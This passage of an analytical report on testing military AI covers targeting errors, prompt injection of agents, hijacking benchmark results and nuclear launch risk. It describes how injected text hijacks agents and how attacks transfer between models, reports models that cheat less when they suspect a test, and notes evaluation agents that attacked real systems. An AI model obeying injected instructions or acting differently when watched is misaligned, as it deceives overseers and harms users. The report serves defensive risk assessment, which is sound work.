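If an intruder then adds 5 false records, dated so that staff won't re-verify them, all 5 get through and the number of wrong strikes rises from 11 to 16. The planted records make up a fifth of the wrong records but nearly a third of the wrong strikes, because the intruder chose dates that would let them escape checking. The rate at which accidental errors get through is therefore likely to understate the rate for deliberate ones. It is still worth measuring because it gives planners a starting point for estimating how likely an attack on the records is to succeed. NIST's risk assessment requires that estimate, and laboratory tests of image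 classifiers can't supply it.

An enemy that knows the records are seldom re-verified may not need to enter the network. It can move a headquarters out of a listed building and let the force waste its weapons on the empty building.

After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could catch errors that busy staff miss, since software can compare every target with recent images. But the benefit depends on the data the software uses, because a program that relies on the same outdated database as Maven will miss the same errors.

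### Deceiving image recognition in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides some public evidence that an enemy can deceive image recognition in combat. The United States gave Ukraine a basic version of Maven after Russia invaded in 2022, and snow, dense foliage and decoys are known to hinder it, according to Airwars. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are "all still camouflaged".

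This estimate comes from a practitioner, and there is no published count of the targets or description of the test. It also doesn't separate ordinary camouflage, which hides a vehicle from people too, from patterns meant to fool software. A force could reasonably conclude from it that automatic targeting misses many hidden vehicles, but couldn't use it to predict the effect of a particular deception.

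Russia's use of car tyres is a more likely example of deception aimed at software. Satellite photographs from 2023 showed tyres laid across the wings of parked bombers. Observers first suspected that the tyres were protection against drones. In 2024 Moore said publicly that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. The photographs are good evidence that Russian crews used tyres, and Moore was well placed to know how they affected American models. No comparable public evidence shows how many bombers the tyres saved, or whether fooling software was their main purpose.

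Parked bombers are large, stationary targets, the kind for which RAND thought big patterns might be practical. A tester could measure the tyres' effect by photographing the same aircraft uncovered, with tyres, and with an ordinary tarpaulin of the same area. The tarpaulin would control for the effect of simply hiding part of the wing.

### Have general benchmarks displaced field tests?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI developers and some government programmes are replacing established safety tests with general benchmarks, sets of tasks meant to show a model's broad abilities. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York. They focus mainly on *foundation models*, large models trained for general tasks, which armed forces adapt for intelligence and targeting.

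They compare this with aviation, where regulators certify each design against requirements for that kind of aircraft and no test exists for vehicles in general. Similarly, they argue, a good score on puzzles can't show that a model is fit to select targets. Military field testing moves through war games, simulation and technical assessments to operations with live forces, and it continues after adoption. Their main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to develop ways of evaluating foundation models. It focused on general capabilities and ended when the Pentagon created a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

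The criticism applies more to general-purpose models than to Maven's image algorithms, because those algorithms have a specific job and the Pentagon measured their accuracy in different conditions. But forces also used Maven in war while still learning its limits. An American commander called the war in Ukraine "our laboratory". Battlefield conditions are realistic, but accuracy is hard to measure there because testers often don't know what was actually in the picture, and an error may come to light only when somebody investigates the deaths.

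Khlaaf and Myers West also warn that errors accumulate when one AI system's output feeds into another. If four stages of targeting are each right 90% of the time, and no stage corrects an earlier one, the final result is right only 66% of the time (0.9^4). They describe an Israeli algorithm that estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data but did not account for phones that were off or children without phones, so a full school might have appeared nearly empty. A force that used such an algorithm to estimate deaths after a strike could repeat the undercount and fail to discover its mistake.

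Their remedy is to set a risk threshold before testing, so that test results can't determine how much risk is acceptable. They want elected representatives, regulators and the public to set the threshold, and engineers to supply the estimates. Their model is the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people and a design target of 0.01.

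They also reproduce a standard scale, *safety integrity levels*, that limits how often a protective function may fail when needed. The last column below applies this scale to the review of proposed targets, assuming that a force processes 13,000 targets in a month and that 2% of them, or 260, are wrong.

| Level | Share of wrong targets that reviewers may miss | Wrong strikes in a month |
|---|---|---|
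| 1 | 1–10% | 2.6–26 |
| 2 | 0.1–1% | 0.26–2.6 |
| 3 | 0.01–0.1% | 0.03–0.26 |
| 4 | 0.001–0.01% | 0.003–0.03 |

Even the second level would allow up to 31 wrong strikes a year at that pace. The threshold should also account for volume. If Maven lets a force process ten times as many targets and the share of wrong ones stays the same, reviewers would have to cut the percentage of wrong targets they miss to a tenth of its old level to keep the number of wrong strikes constant, with less time to review each target.

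### Comparing Maven with human targeting

People also choose wrong targets. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. In the Pentagon's 2024 figures, human analysts failed to identify 16% of objects correctly. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that copies existing procedures can make such errors faster, but he thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

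Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety threshold. They argue that AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do, and that safety depends on preventing harm, regardless of what the average person would have done. They are right that matching human analysts wouldn't make a system acceptable. But a commander also has to choose between methods, and refusing to compare them could leave the force with the worse one.

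The comparison has to include volume as well as accuracy. If analysts propose 100 targets a day and 4% are wrong, the force has 4 wrong targets to catch. If an AI system proposes 1,000 a day and 2% are wrong, the force has 20 to catch. The system has half the error rate but creates five times as many opportunities to kill the wrong people. Whether the extra 884 correct targets justify that risk depends on whether striking them helps to win the war, and Feldstein doubts that it did in Iran.

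A force could measure the error rates of both methods by choosing strikes at random and having a separate team check each target against recent images and other evidence, without telling the team which method had produced it. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 target in 1,000 was wrong, the team would have to check about 3,000 and find no errors, since 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05. Checking that many would be a lot of work for a peacetime exercise, but a force striking at the pace of the first month in Iran hits 3,000 targets in about a week.

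## Security testing of language models for military work

A *language model*, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, learns from huge amounts of text and writes a reply to whatever its users give it. Military staff use such models to summarise messages, draft plans, condense medical notes and write software. Mistakes in these tasks are harder to count than mistaken strikes, because the harm may come only several steps later. After a strike, an investigator can compare the building with recent images and decide whether it was a military target.

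Many more people in the US Department of Defense use language models than use Maven. The department's GenAI.mil platform, which opened in December 2025, gives staff access to commercial models. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reports that by September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform and about 500,000 used it nearly every day. The Maven Smart System had somewhat more than 100,000 users. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gives a higher figure for GenAI.mil, so officials may have counted users differently.

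GenAI.mil offers Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and ChatGPT, which the department approved for unclassified work after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The department also plans to put advanced models on its secret and top-secret networks. Much of the work is routine. Officials have boasted of using the platform for reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

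Staff have also built 100,000 agents on the platform. The agents use language models for jobs such as reading messages, searching files and sending replies. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Army Cyber Command has mapped out a whole network protection team made up of agents.

### Text that carries instructions

A language model usually receives its developers' rules, the user's request and any documents as one input, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from material to work on. An attacker can therefore write instructions into an email, a file or a web page and wait for an agent to read them. This is *instruction injection*, which security researchers usually call indirect prompt injection. If the agent follows the instructions, the attacker has *hijacked* it. As in an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained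 model, but the result can be an action as well as a wrong answer.

The following cases are illustrations.

| Staff work | Text from outside | What a hijacked agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising mail | A supplier's email | Leave out a deadline |
| Planning | A contractor's timetable | Put the wrong date on a convoy |
| Medical notes | A letter from a civilian clinic | Drop an allergy from the summary |
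| Software | Code from a public library | Add a hidden way in |
| Network defence | Records of an intruder's traffic | Ignore the intruder |

The attacker only needs a way to get text in front of the model, not a password or a copy of it. Closed networks keep out most emails from strangers, but intelligence analysts deliberately collect text written by adversaries, including intercepted messages, captured files and foreign websites. A model that summarises this material therefore reads adversaries' text every day.

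The Army wants AI agents that watch its networks and automatically act against intruders, but an official quoted in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) warned that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed".

### Eight hundred findings in military medicine

The department's best-known public test of language models for a particular function was a pilot in military medicine, which it announced in January 2025. Humane Intelligence, a technology non-profit, ran it for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. More than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services, tested three popular language models on summarising clinical notes and answering questions as a medical advice chatbot. According to the announcement, reproduced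 in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, the pilot produced over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases.

The testers knew the work, which is a strength. A nurse is much more likely than a software engineer to notice that a fluent summary has left out something important. But 800 findings are not enough to establish a risk.

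The count has no denominator, like a bare tally of AI incidents, even though 800 findings in 8,000 conversations would be much worse than 800 in 80,000. It also grows with testing effort, as DAGR's totals do, since another 200 testers would probably have found more problems in the same models.

A count also gives every finding the same weight. A clumsy phrase and a missing penicillin allergy each add one to the total. Even the missing allergy harms nobody unless the clinician overlooks it and then prescribes the drug. The following numbers are invented, but they show how much lies between a finding and an injured patient:

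- A model summarises 100,000 notes and drops an allergy from 1 in 1,000, which makes 100 faulty summaries.
- Clinicians who know the patient or check the original catch 90 of them.
- Of the 10 remaining patients, 1 in 20 would otherwise have received the drug, so the expected harm is half a patient.

If a chatbot made the same 100 omissions while advising patients directly, with no clinician to catch them, the expected number of patients harmed would be 5, ten times as many.

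News reports can make the count sound worse. Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025) kept the department's wording about potential vulnerabilities and biases. MeriTalk's *CDAO identifies more than 800 medical AI vulnerabilities* omitted "potential" and "biases", and so described possible biases in replies as vulnerabilities.

The pilot's more lasting product may be its test data. Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* reports that the department said it would develop repeatable datasets for evaluating later tools. Running every new model on the same 1,000 notes would supply the missing denominator for an error rate and let a hospital compare models fairly. This would work well for accidental errors but less well for attacks, because attackers change their methods to avoid a test.

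### From 11% to 81%

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how much a better attack can change the result of a hijacking test. The target was an agent running on an Anthropic model from October 2024. That model was one of the best at resisting hijacking at the time, but newer models have long since replaced it.

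CAISI used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks in an office, a travel service, a messaging system and a bank. In each trial, the agent works on an ordinary request and comes across data containing the attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the office tasks and tested them on the rest, so the attacks had to work on tasks they had not been tuned to. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

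Both tests used the same model, so a buyer who saw only the 11% figure would have badly underestimated the danger. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an enemy may not need to know a headquarters' procedures in detail to attack its agents. As in DARPA's physical tests, the score depends on the red team's skill as well as the system's weakness.

CAISI also examined five of the attacker's tasks separately and found an average success rate of 57%. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. Data theft succeeded less often than the average, but a single success would be far more serious than the email. Running a malicious program on the user's computer succeeded often and was also serious, since it opens the way to ordinary hacking. A commander could not tell from the average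 alone which permission to take away from the agent.

### What repeated attempts add

A language model can respond differently to the same text on different occasions, so an attack that fails in the morning may work in the afternoon. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a 2% chance per attempt, 25 attempts give 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40%. The table applies the formula to other cases.

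| Chance per attempt | 5 attempts | 25 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 12% | 39% |
| 2% | 10% | 40% | 87% |
| 8.5% | 36% | 89% | almost 100% |

Cutting the rate from 2% to 0.5% makes the agent four times as robust, but an attacker can cancel the improvement by sending four times as many emails, which takes almost no extra effort.

But the formula can overestimate the chance of success. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each of the five tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one success on each task would have been almost certain. The 57% was an average across tasks that often succeeded and tasks that seldom did, and some of the latter evidently still failed after 25 attempts.

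A 2% attack success rate could mean that every attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding, whatever the task, so an attacker who tries 25 times has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. It could also mean that the attack always works on one task in fifty and never on the rest, so repeating it adds nothing and the rate stays at 2%. These are the two extremes, and testers can tell them apart only by repeating the attack on each task. Testers should also record whether anyone notices the failed attempts, because an agent that reports the second of 25 suspicious emails may prevent the other 23.

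### Scores depend on who attacked

Competitions let testers collect a wider range of attacks than one red team would think of. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models, mostly from 2025. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

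In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. In one, an attack on an email assistant succeeded only if the assistant marked a message about an important contract deadline as read and left it out of the user's summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts, but its reply met the conditions in only about half of those. The 16% is the more relevant figure for a headquarters whose files have already gone to the enemy.

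The success rate here also depends on whether it is calculated from attempts or submissions, because participants could try an attack many times before submitting it to the judges. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions, and a supplier could truthfully advertise either figure.

Attack rates also varied with the kind of work, at 4.8% for agents using tools such as mail or banking services, 3.1% for agents operating a computer screen, and 2.5% for agents writing software. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the software tasks resembled examples from the models' safety training. A force therefore shouldn't assume that a model's score for programming also holds for an agent that reads mail. A more capable model also isn't necessarily more secure, since the correlation between models' scores on a difficult science test and their attack rates was weak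 and not statistically significant.

After the competition, the team reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the others 44–81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten the weakest models seldom worked on the strongest. An enemy could therefore develop an attack on the most robust model it can buy and have a good chance of it working on a weaker one. This is a particular problem for GenAI.mil, because anyone can practise on the public versions of its commercial models. The military versions may have extra safeguards, but practising on the public ones would still help an enemy.

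Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability to a single exchange, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers would often lack this information, but more skilled ones could still exceed the rates. Most participants were probably less capable than a state's cyber unit, and CAISI's own result rose sevenfold once specialists worked on one model. Dziemian and colleagues also warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real use, because participants spread their effort unevenly.

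Test results for defences also apply only to the kinds of attack tested. Dziemian and colleagues cite research by Nasr and colleagues (2025) in which attackers who adapted to a defence easily got past mechanisms with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Designers can reach 0% by testing against a list of known attacks. If 300 attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%, but only for attacks drawn from the same source, and an enemy who has studied the defence will choose different ones.

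CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security tests have to keep changing as attackers do. The organisers had repeated the competition several times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which also describes a public contest with prizes for attacks on finished agent products. Testing a finished product is closer to what a military force needs because it includes the permissions and filters around the model. But the results provide little evidence of how well the product would resist attacks invented after the test.

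### Models that suspect a test

Relying on a test score also means assuming that the model will behave the same way in service. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

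A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting differently, but Anthropic's own audits found signs that the suspicion sometimes changes what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, researchers' readings of the model's internal state linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous.

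*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it often cheated. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. A tester who measured Fable 5.2 only in obvious tests would have thought it much more honest than it was.

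Safety tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a great deal. The correct purpose and a false one moved the results in opposite directions.

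None of these experiments measured instruction injection, so the size of the effect on hijacking rates is unknown, but it could be large. In a hypothetical case, a model obeys hidden instructions 0.5% of the time when it suspects a test and 5.5% of the time when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 90% of test runs, the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%. If it is suspicious in only 10% of real tasks, the rate in service is 5%. More test runs would make the 1% estimate more precise but would not correct this underestimate.

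The error can be in either direction, so testers can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin, but they can make the test more like actual use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* takes real conversations with a recent model, removes identifying details, and uses them to simulate how a new model would behave once deployed. A headquarters could do something similar with its own past requests, inserting attacks into some of the documents and running everything on its classified network. It would have plenty of peacetime requests but few from a war, when staff would ask for different things under more pressure.

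### Limiting the harm when an attack succeeds

A force can limit what a successful attack does even if nobody can reliably estimate the maximum attack success rate. Dziemian and colleagues recommend restricting agents' capabilities and keeping untrusted text away from the part of a system that decides what to do next. AISI applies a similar principle to its own test environments. After models it was testing took actions against real people outside the test, AISI (2026) wrote that these environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

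In the risk formula, an assessor sets the chance that an attack fools the model to 100% and measures everything else. If the risk is still acceptable, the force doesn't need to know how often attacks actually fool the model.

For example, an agent might read contractors' emails and draft a convoy schedule, and an enemy might send it 20 emails a month with instructions to change a date. One headquarters relies on the model, which obeyed 2% of attacks in testing, and nobody checks the drafts, so it can expect 0.4 wrong dates a month. Another assumes that all 20 attacks work but has an officer compare each date with the original email. The officer catches 95% of the changes, so this headquarters can expect 1 wrong date a month. If the enemy improves its attack as much as CAISI's red team did and succeeds 81% of the time, the first headquarters can expect about 16 wrong dates a month, while the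 second can still expect no more than 1.

Testers would then need to measure the officer's 95%. They could plant false dates in real drafts, at the usual workload, and count how many the officers catch. The false dates would have to look plausible, since the competition showed that a hijacked agent can hide what it has done. Asking officers to read the full record of an agent's actions probably wouldn't work, because Dziemian and colleagues consider these records too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. An officer who approves one date at a time has a better chance of catching errors, though that advantage may disappear when there are hundreds to approve.

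What else to measure depends on the agent's permissions:

| What the agent may do | Worst result of a hijacking | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the schedule | An officer approves a false date | Share of planted errors that officers catch |
| Send messages | The enemy learns the route | Share of forbidden messages that the network blocks |
| Change the live schedule | Trucks go to the wrong place | Time until staff notice and restore the schedule |

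The barriers that isolate an agent from other systems also need testing. AISI had given its agents internet access for a cybersecurity test, and in a small number of runs they used it against real systems. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. Since even a specialist institute can misjudge its barriers, a headquarters should have a red team take control of an agent and see how far it can get from there.

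Testers should report how much a restriction limits an agent's usefulness as well as how much it improves security. An agent that can't open attachments is hard to hijack through them, but it may also be useless to a logistics officer whose suppliers send timetables as attachments. Testers could judge whether the restriction is worth having by comparing how many tasks staff finish with and without it.

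Limiting an agent's permissions gives the least protection when the agent writes summaries, because the text alone can cause harm. An agent that can only write text can still omit an enemy unit from a commander's morning briefing. Staff could check a random one in ten summaries against the original documents. They would then have a 10% chance of checking a particular poisoned summary and a 41% chance of checking at least one of five. This would help them discover a long campaign, but it would be poor protection against a single omission on the day of an attack. For such a briefing, somebody probably has to read the most important sources anyway, which reduces the time the model saves.

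FAS's *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon standardise safety thresholds when it buys AI, run adversarial tests before deployment and keep testing throughout a model's life. A threshold for the attack success rate alone would have to change with every new attack. A contract for a medical summariser could instead limit how many missed allergies reach a prescribing doctor per 100,000 notes. The supplier would have to meet that limit in a trial where testers have tampered with the letters from outside clinics.

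## A numerical limit on the risk of accidental nuclear launch

In December 2024, Saltini and Pan proposed that nuclear-armed states agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, for example 1 in 10,000,000 per year, and configure their command systems to stay below it. Each state would decide how to do this.

Three weeks earlier, the American and Chinese presidents had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Saltini and Pan think that such promises to keep a *human in the loop* can create a false sense of security. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin writes that a state could keep the promise and still be in danger if computers processed all the satellite and radar data without human help and sent the national leader a confident recommendation. The leader would make the decision but would know only what the AI had supplied,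 and people often defer too readily to computers, a tendency called *automation bias*.

The promises also differ in scope. The United States has pledged to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, which could include judging early-warning data. The joint statement with China mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The model from nuclear power

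American regulators used to write *prescriptive* rules that told reactor builders what safety features to install, such as backup systems for particular accidents, without explicitly considering how likely each accident was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 quantified the risks with *probabilistic risk assessment*, which multiplies and adds the probabilities along each chain of events that leads to an accident. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expanded its research into the method.

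By 1986 the commission had also set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material, averaged over all accidents, should happen less than once in 1,000,000 years of reactor operation. A fleet of 100 reactors that only just met this benchmark would average one large release every 10,000 years.

A *performance-based* rule states the result a designer has to achieve. In the commission's skydiving example, a regulator could require the parachute to open above 5,000 feet and let the maker choose between a ripcord and an automatic device. Saltini and Pan think this approach suits AI because states will use it in different ways and new models will fail in new ways. A limit on accidental launches would apply equally to a command system that runs on floppy disks and one that uses the latest AI.

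Nuclear regulators kept some prescriptive rules for cases where they couldn't define an objective measure of performance, and they still require layers of safeguards that are very unlikely to fail together. Testers also can't observe accidental launches the way they can drop a parachute a thousand times to see when it opens.

### How strict is 1 in 10 million?

Saltini and Pan want each nuclear-armed state to stay below the limit. If all nine were exactly at the limit, the chance of an accidental launch somewhere would be 9 in 10 million per year, or about 1 in 11,000 over a century.

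If such a launch led to a war that killed 100 million people, the limit would allow each state an expected 10 deaths a year. Starr's design target for nuclear power, 0.01 deaths a year per million people, gives the same figure for a population of a billion. But this figure averages a very small chance of catastrophe with a near certainty of no deaths, and a society could reasonably want a much lower figure for a disaster it might not recover from. Saltini and Pan accept that even 1 in 10 million might be too high.

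The limit comes from a broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear weapon use. A system can meet one and fail the other, so a state would need to apply both tests. Suppose a command system without AI has a launch risk of 1 in 100,000 per year, and adding AI cuts it to 1 in 1 million. The system is ten times safer but still exceeds the limit. If AI instead raised the risk from 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 20 million, the system would meet the limit even though AI had made it 50 times more dangerous.

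### An event tree for a false warning

An *event tree* starts with one failure and branches at each safeguard that could stop it from causing an accident. In Saltini and Pan's example, an AI model *hallucinates*, or reports something that isn't there, and the false data suggest an attack. Backup systems might correct the data automatically, or operators might check the original readings. If both safeguards fail, the false data become the basis for a recommendation to strike.

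They give no probabilities for these steps, so the following numbers are invented.

| Step | Chance | Annual chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| AI reports a false threat | 0.1 times a year | 1 in 10 |
| Automatic checks miss it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Operators accept it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Leaders order a launch | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |

The result is ten times lower than the limit. But multiplying the operators' usual failure rate by that of the automatic checks assumes that the two fail independently. A false report that gets past the automatic checks is probably an unusually convincing one, so operators are more likely to believe it too. If they accept half of the reports that reach them this way, the annual risk is

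0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0000005

or 5 in 10 million, five times the limit. Nobody has become less careful in this version. The operators may still catch 99% of false reports overall, and an assessor who measured only that average would approve the system.

To stay within the limit, operators can accept at most 1 in 10 of the false reports that pass the automatic checks. This is a much more useful requirement for a commander than 1 in 10 million, because an exercise can test it.

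Leaders may also trust a warning more because operators have confirmed it. If leaders would act on 1 in 10 confirmed warnings, and operators still accept half the reports they receive, the risk rises to 1 in 20,000 per year. Shanahan, a retired US general, warns that leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they see. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems. A hundred systems form 4,950 pairs, and an assessor would have to check each pair for shared data, software or staff.

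The limit also applies to the combined risk from all kinds of initial failure. Twelve unrelated failures, each with an annual risk of 1 in 100 million, would together exceed it. The calculated total omits the risk from any failure that the assessors overlook.

An accident in November 1979 shows how easy it would be to leave one out. Somebody loaded a training tape into a working American command computer, which set off a false alarm. Lin argues that an AI responsible for combining all early-warning data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a realistic tape contains the same data that sensors would produce in an actual attack. Somebody had to look beyond the data to recognise the mistake.

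An automatic check that used only those data would therefore fail every time. If such a mix-up happened once in 50 years and the operators and leaders failed as often as in the table, the risk would be 0.02 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.001, or 2 in 10 million per year. That risk alone would exceed the limit, even though the tape would cause a false warning only a fifth as often as the hallucinating model.

### An enemy who chooses the moment

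Saltini and Pan list cyberattacks among the risks of AI, but their example starts with an accidental error. An attacker can wait for a crisis, when leaders already expect a strike, and can prepare to defeat several safeguards at once.

Suppose an intruder plants a false report that the automatic checks are certain to miss and alters the original readings so that operators are certain to accept it. In a crisis, leaders might act on 1 in 10 such warnings. To keep the launch risk within the limit, the chance of this attack would then have to be below 1 in 1,000,000 per year. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 would put the launch risk at 1 in 10,000 per year, a thousand times the limit. Modelling the enemy's choices, as Camacho and colleagues did for self-driving cars, could help narrow the range of estimates. But no intelligence service is likely to have enough evidence to tell whether the chance is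 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000.

Few governments would want to provoke a nuclear launch against themselves, so the chance of such an attack may well be very small. But the attacker need not be the country the launch would target. Chinese and American experts have discussed third parties who might use cyber operations to start a conflict between the two countries, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

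States would also have to agree on whether a launch provoked by an attacker counts as accidental. If it doesn't, a state could meet the limit while remaining easy to deceive, and the number wouldn't measure the vulnerabilities that worried Saltini.

### Thirty million years without a launch

Operating records can't confirm that a state meets the limit. If a system causes accidental launches at an average rate of *λ* per year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is

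e^(−*λT*)

To show with 95% confidence that *λ* is below 1 in 10 million, the chance of seeing no accident in *T* system-years must be at most 5% when *λ* equals 1 in 10 million. That gives *T* = ln(20) / 0.0000001, or about 30 million system-years.

If all nine nuclear-armed states had possessed their weapons since 1945, they would have accumulated 729 system-years by 2026. With no accidental launches in that time, the 95% upper bound on the risk of an accidental launch would be about 1 in 240 per system per year, about 41,000 times the limit. The true number of system-years is smaller, and most of them came before modern AI.

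In probabilistic risk assessment, testers avoid this problem by testing each step separately. For the version of the tree that just meets the limit, they would need the following numbers of failure-free trials to support each figure at 95% confidence.

| Claim | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Operators accept no more than 1 in 10 false reports that beat the automatic checks | 29 |
| Automatic checks miss no more than 1 in 100 false reports | 299 |
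| Leaders act on no more than 1 in 1,000 false warnings | about 3,000 |

Testing the operators and automatic checks is feasible. Testers could insert false reports into exercises and test the operators only with those that got past the automatic checks. But no president will take part in 3,000 simulated attacks, and any president who did would know that no cities were at stake. Shanahan considers exercises and war games crucial but insufficient, because no current model or simulation can capture all of nuclear command during a real crisis.

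There are few historical cases to use instead. Su and colleagues report a common concern that there have been too few nuclear crises to train AI systems properly, and an assessor who wants to know how leaders behave has the same problem. They cite the Petrov incident of 1983, when a partly automated Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack that wasn't happening. The incident proves that false reports reach operators, but it is little evidence of how often other officers would believe one.

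Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method is weak at assessing people, organisations and safety culture. For example, operators who have handled 50 false alarms may check the next one less carefully, and a commander who punishes delay may discourage them from checking at all. These influences can affect every human step in the tree at once, and the influences themselves can change whenever a new commander arrives.

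### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

Failure rates are usually harder to calculate for AI models than for pumps and valves. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that an assessor can calculate the reliability of a power network from the known failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers. A neural network has no such parts with separate failure rates, and its developers may retrain or replace it. The paper compares assessing a neural network to assessing a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

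They therefore recommend estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and recording the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. They designed their framework for general-purpose AI and harm to society, but the same approach would work for an event tree.

Suppose each of the four numbers in the original tree could be up to about three times higher or lower than its estimate, a tenfold range. The launch risk could then be anywhere from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 1 million per year. The limit lies within that range, so the single figure of 1 in 100 million made the risk look misleadingly low. The extremes are unlikely, since all four estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and every value within each tenfold range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 4% chance that the true risk exceeds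 the limit.

A government might accept a 4% chance of being wrong, but it should be less comfortable with that figure if the same optimistic officials supplied all four estimates, because their errors would probably be in the same direction.

### Lin's alternative to a single number

Lin doubts that one measure can capture the risks of AI in nuclear forces. He offers six criteria for judging a particular use and calls them incommensurate, meaning they have no common unit. A use makes more sense if it meets more of them. The entries below apply his criteria to predictive maintenance, one of his examples of a low-stakes use, and to a system that combines early-warning data.

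| Criterion | Predicting when missile parts will fail | Combining early-warning data |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have minor consequences | Usually | No |
| Companies do something similar | Yes | Only in part |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Minutes at most |
| The facts can confirm or refute the output | Yes, by inspecting the part | Perhaps too late |
| Everything else works if the AI fails | Yes | Only if staff keep a separate display |
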